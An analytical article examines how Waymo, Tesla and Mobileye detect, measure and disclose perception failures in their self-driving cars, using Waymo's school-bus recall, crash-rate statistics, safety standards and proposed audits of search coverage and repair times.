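Waymo also gathered data with the district's help. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) includes the company's description of a December meeting with the district to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". According to an account of the session in the Oregon Legislature's records, Waymo brought two cars to a parking lot, the district supplied seven school buses from different manufacturers, and the tests took four hours. District staff did whatever Waymo's people asked. The official who described the session said "another two or three violations" followed.

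Waymo already had thousands of recorded encounters a week, but the seven parked buses were probably useful because someone could switch their lights on and off. This meant Waymo could know whether the lights were flashing in every frame, whereas an annotator or auto-labeller has to judge that from the images in a road recording.

Flashing lights are hard for a camera to detect reliably. Suppose a strobe flashes twice a second, for a twentieth of a second each time. A camera that takes very short exposures will show it unlit in about nine frames out of ten. Software that judges each frame separately would usually conclude that the strobe is switched off, and software that combines frames has to handle flash patterns that vary between manufacturers.

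The session makes sense if Waymo suspected a perception problem as well as the planning problem it described in its filing. It can't have covered much else, because parked buses in a lot don't reproduce oncoming traffic, children at the kerb or a lorry that blocks half the lights.

The January incident also suggests a perception failure. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a prompt to a remote-assistance worker: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus's red lights were flashing and two stop arms were out, but the worker answered "No" and the car drove past.

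The worker's mistake was the immediate cause, and the November fix would not have prevented it. But the software would not have needed to send the question if it had identified the lights with high confidence. When the NTSB published the report in March, it had not yet determined a probable cause and was still examining the other Austin incidents.

By November 2026, NHTSA had enough later incidents to open a query into the recall. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will try to establish what caused the later incidents in the query, which covers 2,895 vehicles. Austin's count rose only from 19 to 24 between the lawyers' letter and mid-January, so NHTSA must be counting many incidents since then, counting incidents elsewhere, or leaving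 out some of the early ones.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but part of the period was during the school holidays, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, as happened in the first event in Waymo's chronology.

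### Did a search of the logs find any of them first?

None of the five filings describes a search of recorded driving that found the problem before it happened on a public road. The school-bus filing comes closest. The first known event happened about a week after the wide release. It was identified through "field monitoring", but the filing doesn't say when it was identified. Engineers found the cause in October while analyzing rising rates of illegal passes, so Waymo must have been counting these events somehow.

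"Field monitoring" could mean software that checks every log for traffic violations, or staff who watch for complaints and news videos. The chronology doesn't give the day in October when the analysis began, so it could have started before NHTSA opened its investigation or because of it. It is also unclear whether Austin's letter prompted Waymo to approve the fix one day later, because its engineers had already worked out the cause.

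In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to explain how it first learned of each incident and, for those it found internally, by what process. The answers could also be used to measure how well Waymo's monitoring works. Austin's bus cameras record passes independently of Waymo's cars, so they provide the kind of outside sample that Tesla lacked for its hidden stop signs. For example, if Waymo's monitoring had flagged 15 of Austin's 19 passes before the district reported them, its coverage of such events would be about 79 per cent.

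Waymo could have searched for this failure with a simple rule that selects every clip in which one of its cars moves past a school bus with the stop arm out. The rule would work if the software recorded the arm and the car drove on anyway, which is how Waymo described the defect. It would work less well if the software misread the bus's signals.

Searching older recordings would not have helped with every case, because some faults arrived with new software. Cruise's fault came with a release in January 2023, ten weeks before the crash, and Waymo's school-bus fault appeared with the August 2025 release. Earlier logs could contain thousands of buses that the older software had handled well. To catch these faults in advance, engineers had to run the new software on the old scenes, and in a simulator that could respond when the car moved off too early.

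The filings are also a biased sample. If Waymo finds a weakness in its logs and corrects it before release, it normally has no defect on the road to report. Suppose a company has 1,000 weaknesses, finds 990 by searching its data, and files reports on the other ten after they cause collisions. A company whose searches found none of its weaknesses would also file reports that begin with collisions, but more of them. So these five cases show that serious faults got past whatever searches and tests the companies ran, but not what share of faults the searches catch.

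The companies also choose the wording of these filings. In all five, the "Description of the Cause" field is blank or marked "not reported", so the causes given here come from the companies' descriptions of the defects.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo usually responds by citing its crash record, using comparisons it made itself. When it announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that Waymo has "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers", as quoted in Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. More recently, Waymo claimed 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*.

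Comparisons of Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers can be accurate and still be little help in judging how quickly Waymo finds a particular fault. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious-injury crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have five, or 95 per cent fewer. That figure would not change if the cars illegally passed school buses fifty times without a collision, however long the fault went unnoticed. If one of those passes seriously injured a child, the figure would fall to 94 per cent. Equally, a fault that takes a year to find is not evidence that the cars are more dangerous overall than human drivers.

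Peña also said he was confident that Waymo is safer than human drivers around school buses. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, he points out that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year before the district brought the number down. The NTSB's account of the January incident supports his general point, since five other vehicles passed the same bus.

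But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars. At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo would reach about 54 in a 36-week school year, or roughly half a per cent of 10,000. Its cars would have a lower violation rate than human drivers only if they made up more than half a per cent of the traffic that meets Austin's school buses. Measured against the district's reduced total, that share would have to be larger still. Waymo did not give its share of this traffic when it made the claim.

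In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had run out from behind a double-parked car, and her injuries were minor. Blad reports that, according to Waymo, the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact. Using its own model, Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14. The comparison assumes that the human was also driving at 17 when the child appeared. A driver who had slowed to 10 because school was about to start might have stopped in time. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools at those hours.

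## What outsiders can and cannot check

The kind of source largely determines what an outsider can check, because companies choose what to disclose in their talks, papers and press releases.

| Claim | Kind of source | What an outsider can reproduce | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla more or less fixed the detection of bicycles carried on cars | Investor event | Nothing | Error rates before and after, including cyclists merged with cars |
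| About 10 per cent of the images in Tesla's search showed a hidden stop sign, and a pass rate rose from 40 to 99 per cent | Technical talk | Nothing | Coverage, number of tests, dates |
| A small classifier can select images by using the main network's features | Patent | The method, on an open network | Whether Tesla's cars use it, and how well |
| Tesla's 221 triggers gathered a million clips | Technical talk | Nothing | How many real errors each trigger found |
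| Rare example mining improves the detection of large vehicles | Paper and public dataset | Most of the experiment, with another detector | The effect on Waymo's own cars |
| Rare scenes make up 0.03 per cent of Waymo's driving | Paper and public dataset | Tests of driving paths, but not the search | Coverage, and what the cars' software detected |
| Waymo has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers | Company website | Much of the comparison, from crash reports and published mileage | Perception failures that caused no crash |
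| Mobileye can search a 200-petabyte archive in seconds | Press release | Nothing | Precision, coverage, share of the archive searched |
| Mobileye's Meteor finds the causes of failures | Company articles | The mathematical argument about rare scenes | Number of causes proposed and confirmed, error rates after training |
| REM gathered data on 34.5 billion miles in a year | Annual report | Nothing | Missed signs, and how often cars report on each road |

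Waymo's papers are the easiest to check, because anyone can download the recordings, hide most of the labels and repeat the experiment. A successful repeat would confirm that the method works on 1,150 research scenes, but not that Waymo's cars got better at detecting flatbed trailers.

Five figures would tell an outsider most about how well a company finds and repairs failures. The public record on them is thin.

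| Figure | Tesla | Waymo | Mobileye |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miles searched | None | 6.4 million in one search, 20 million in an earlier tool | None, though the archive held about 267,000 hours in 2022 |
| Coverage | None | None | None |
| Time from first occurrence to repair | None for the cases in its talks | 16 days to about two years, in four safety recalls | None |
| Remaining error rate | About 1 per cent, on an unknown number of tests | Only for research detectors | None |
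| Failures still open | Only what regulators disclose | Only what regulators disclose | None |

### What a 99 per cent pass rate proves

Karpathy didn't say how many tests his 99 per cent figure was based on. The 95 per cent interval for a network's true pass rate runs from about 94.6 to nearly 100 per cent if it passes 99 out of 100 tests, but from about 98.8 to 99.2 per cent if it passes 9,900 out of 10,000.

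Suppose a fleet passes 1,000 hidden stop signs a week. After 100 tests, the company could estimate only that it would miss between almost none and about 54 of them each week. Running 10,000 tests would narrow that range to between 8 and 12.

Both intervals assume that the tests are independent. If the 10,000 pictures show only 100 different signs, and the network gets either all or none of the pictures of each sign right, the pictures provide no more information than 100 tests. The intervals also account only for chance, not for any heavily covered signs that the search missed.

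Outsiders can do this sort of calculation when a company publishes counts. Waymo's safety dashboard covers about 221 million driverless miles up to March 2026 and claims 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, or 47 fewer. Human drivers would therefore have had about 50 such crashes, and Waymo had about three. Three crashes are consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance, so the true reduction is probably between 82 and 99 per cent. (This treats the figure for human drivers as exact, which it isn't.)

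### Miles, coverage and time

The number of miles searched means little without the coverage, which is the share of relevant scenes the search would catch. Suppose engineers search 6.4 million miles for fallen motorcyclists and find none. If the search would have caught every one, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that such scenes occur less than about once every 2.1 million miles. If it would have caught only a tenth, it is equivalent to a complete search of 640,000 miles, and they can say only that such scenes occur less than about once every 210,000 miles.

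Repair times matter more in a larger fleet. If a fault occurs once in a million miles, 4,000 robotaxis each driving 200 miles a day would encounter it once or twice in the two days Cruise took to correct its bus fault, and about 45 times in the 56 days of Waymo's school-bus case. Tesla's subscribers, who drive roughly 57 million miles a day, would encounter it about 3,200 times in 56 days.

The timelines in the recall filings begin at the first *known* event. If the fault had been occurring for 30 days before anyone noticed, the robotaxis would have encountered it another 24 times.

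To judge a count of repairs, outsiders also need to know how many failures are still open. A company could make the same announcement of 50 repairs with two known failures left or 450.

### Estimating the failures that nobody has found

A company can estimate how many failures it hasn't found from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

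Suppose one search of fleet data finds 120 kinds of perception failure, a second finds 80, and 40 kinds appear in both. The second search found 40 of the first search's 120, which is a third. If it also found a third of all the kinds that exist, then its 80 are a third of the total:

total = 120 × 80 / 40 = 240

Together the searches found 120 + 80 − 40 = 160 of an estimated 240 kinds, so about 80 remain unseen. The 95 per cent interval for the total is roughly 200 to 280, which puts the number unseen at roughly 40 to 120.

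The calculation assumes that failures found by the first search are no easier for the second search to find than any others. Two searches that rely on the same network break this assumption, because both work best on objects that the network almost detects. Suppose they therefore share 70 kinds of failure instead of 40. The estimate becomes 120 × 80 / 70, or about 137. Together the searches have found 130 kinds, so only about seven seem to remain. If there are really 240, the company has missed 110.

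A better pair of searches would use different evidence, such as a trigger classifier and reports from car owners. Even these are not fully independent, because low sun can blind both the camera and the owner. The estimate can also be too high. If one search covers mostly night driving and the other mostly daytime driving, they might share only ten kinds of failure, which gives a total of 960. The estimate is also too high if one team records "sign behind leaves", the other records "sign behind hedge", and nobody notices that they mean the same thing.

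A company could publish the three numbers without revealing a single image or trigger. None of the three appears to have done so.

### What the standards ask for

Under ISO 21448, a developer has to set up a field monitoring process before release. Once the vehicles are on the road, the developer has to look for hazards it hadn't anticipated, including new triggering conditions, then assess the risk and act if it is unreasonable.

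UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, calls for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Safety performance indicators are used to monitor whether the claims in that argument hold. For example, a safety case might claim that the car misses fewer than one stop sign in 100,000. The indicator is the miss rate measured on the road. If it rises above the limit, the claim is false and the developer has to correct the car or the argument.

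ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It includes problems specific to machine learning, such as scenes in the field that differ from the training data, or a network that gets worse at something after retraining. Developers are supposed to use what they learn from the field to update their data sets and safety argument.

All three standards let developers decide how to search, and none requires them to publish the results. The stop-sign indicator needs a separate source, such as a map or a sample checked by people, because the car can't count a sign it missed. Without one, a car that misses many signs could still score very well on the indicator.

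### What regulators and auditors can see

Regulators can ask for much of the missing evidence. NHTSA has already told Waymo to explain how it first learned of each school-bus incident. But the public may never see the answers. In November 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported that NHTSA had asked Tesla 21 questions about its Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, and that the public version of Tesla's answers contained no information.

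*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports. A car could stop in a lane because it detected an obstacle that wasn't there, because its planning software failed, or because the driver didn't respond to warnings. Outsiders can't tell from the redacted reports which of these happened, though NHTSA may know.

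The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, probably had the closest outside look at Tesla's system before approving FSD (Supervised) in April 2026. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says that it did more than 1,000 test runs of its own, spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, and checked how Tesla collected and analysed its data. Tesla must also report to RDW monthly instead of annually. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 requirements. RDW withholds some of this material because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it.

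The European Transport Safety Council questioned the approval in a letter, *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), which said that the system appeared to go beyond what forthcoming UN rules foresaw. A Reuters investigation later found that Tesla had given regulators safety statistics that independent researchers called misleading, according to EVXL's *Dutch Minister Backs RDW On Tesla FSD* (2026). The Dutch transport minister replied that RDW had not relied on those statistics.

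RDW also says that cars with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". Stockopedia's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval* gives Tesla's own count as three collisions on smaller roads in 23.6 million kilometres. Both can be true if RDW judged the three collisions irrelevant, perhaps because other drivers caused them. At 95 per cent confidence, no incidents in 24 million kilometres supports a rate below about one per 8 million kilometres, but counting the three collisions raises that limit to about one per 3 million.

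Outsiders can sometimes prompt an official review with very little evidence. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition of 23 September alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three video links, and on 9 October NHTSA opened a review to decide whether to investigate. Video can show that a car was speeding, but NHTSA would need Tesla's logs to find out whether the car missed the sign, used an outdated map, or read the sign correctly and sped anyway.

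Of the three companies, we found published results of third-party safety audits only for Waymo. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case and remote-assistance programmes. Waymo (2024) announced an earlier TÜV SÜD review of how Waymo works with emergency services.

In the safety case audit, TÜV SÜD reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff to check that they applied the policies. For remote assistance, it also spent several days watching operations. It found that both programmes followed industry best practice. Waymo's summary gives no perception error rate, search coverage or time to repair, so these are audits of procedures. Two months after the announcement, a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. One mistake doesn't discredit the audit, but an outsider can't tell from the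 audit how often workers make such mistakes.

### The UN regulation in late 2026

A UN regulation will soon give authorities in many countries more of this evidence. In June 2026 a UN vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted on the rules, all in favor. The United States, Canada and China were among 13 countries that approved them in a separate vote under a 1998 agreement, which doesn't require members to accept each other's vehicle approvals.

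The regulation under the 1958 agreement was not yet in force in November 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. That seems unlikely after a unanimous vote. Under the 1998 agreement, each country still has to decide how much to put into its own law. A country that can't adopt the rules has to explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

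Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system and a safety case, and their cars will have to record safety-relevant data. They will also have to report "critical and significant occurrences" to authorities, according to the European website Connected Automated Driving. According to session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on this evidence than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Much will therefore depend on how each authority judges the evidence. Guidance on it, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), was still a draft when it was due for discussion in September.

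In a country that adopts them, the rules would apply to a Waymo robotaxi or a driverless car that uses Mobileye's system, but not to Tesla's FSD (Supervised), because they don't cover driver-assistance systems. The reports go to authorities, as they already do under the EU's regulation on automated driving, published on EUR-Lex. People outside the company may not learn of a perception failure that causes no reportable occurrence.

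### The case for keeping data private

Fleet recordings show faces, number plates and people's homes, and a month of one customer's recordings could show where she works and when she is away. Privacy is a good reason to withhold Tesla's raw clips, but not the number of tests behind a pass rate. Companies can also release some street video, as Waymo has done in its public datasets.

Tesla also has a competitive reason to withhold a full list of its triggers, which would show rivals which scenes its engineers find difficult and save them years of work. But sharing a failure could also prevent a crash in a rival's car, so the public may benefit from the same disclosure that removes the company's advantage. Publishing a coverage figure, such as 60 per cent, would help rivals much less than publishing the list.

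Tesla has used confidentiality broadly. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, it asked NHTSA to redact parts of its robotaxi crash reports as confidential business information. Details that later came out showed that a remote operator had been driving in at least two of the crashes. In one, the car went over a kerb and into a metal fence. In another, it hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles an hour. Anyone who had blamed the driving software for those crashes would have been wrong, so the redaction probably didn't help Tesla's case either.

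Companies also have reason to worry that people will misuse raw counts. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal records, under a definition that includes any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property. That count sounds alarming to readers who don't know how far the cars drove and how minor many of the contacts were.

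Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) faced this problem when comparing automated vehicles with human drivers in *Rise of the machines*. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), they first discarded about a quarter of the reports, such as those where no crash took place. They judged that human drivers would probably have reported only 22 per cent of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

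Outsiders could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. US companies have to report crashes but not miles, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Publishing it helped Waymo, since knowing the miles driven is usually the best protection against a misleading crash count.

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations that plays down edge cases, according to Infobae.

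Counts of discovered failures can also mislead, because a company that searches well finds more of them. Suppose company A has 100 kinds of failure and finds 90, while company B has 300 and finds 60. B still has 240 undiscovered kinds and A has 10, but a reader who saw only the counts would think B's cars were better.

### Disclosures that would avoid these problems

An auditor could measure coverage with planted test cases. Suppose she mixes 200 recordings of rare scenes that the company has never seen into its archive, without telling the engineers, and the company's searches return 140 of them. Coverage is then 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 63 to 76 per cent. Tesla's triggers run in the cars, so she would instead play the recordings through a copy of the car's software. She would publish one percentage for each type of scene without releasing any video.

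The result would depend on how she chose the recordings. If she used only scenes that engineers already discuss at conferences, the company would probably score too well. She could take some from crash reports, complaints and other companies' fleets, and replace them each year so that nobody could tune the search to them.

Audited records would show how quickly a company notices and corrects perception failures. For each failure, the company would record when it first occurred, when staff noticed it and when every car had the correction, and an auditor would check those dates against the logs. Once engineers know what a failure looks like, they can search older recordings for the first occurrence. Tesla's cars upload only selected clips, so the date of the first occurrence may be lost.

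The company would do better to publish the median and longest repair times than a single average. If nine repairs take 10 days each and one takes 700, the average is 79 days, though no repair took close to that long. The company should also include failures it has not yet repaired, since it could otherwise improve its figures by never repairing the hardest ones.

The third disclosure is a count of failures by type, such as missed signs, false obstacles and misidentified objects, with the miles searched, the number repaired and the number still open. Dividing each company's count by its coverage in the planted tests makes the counts comparable. If company A finds 90 failures at 90 per cent coverage and company B finds 60 at 20 per cent, the estimated totals are 100 for A and 300 for B, even though A reported more failures.

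Publishing unrepaired failures carries some risk, because a prankster could copy a scene that cars are known to misread. Companies can reduce that risk by reporting failures in broad categories. For example, a company could report that it had found 14 kinds of failure involving partly hidden stop signs and repaired 11 of them. That would inform the public without revealing which branch at which junction would hide a sign.
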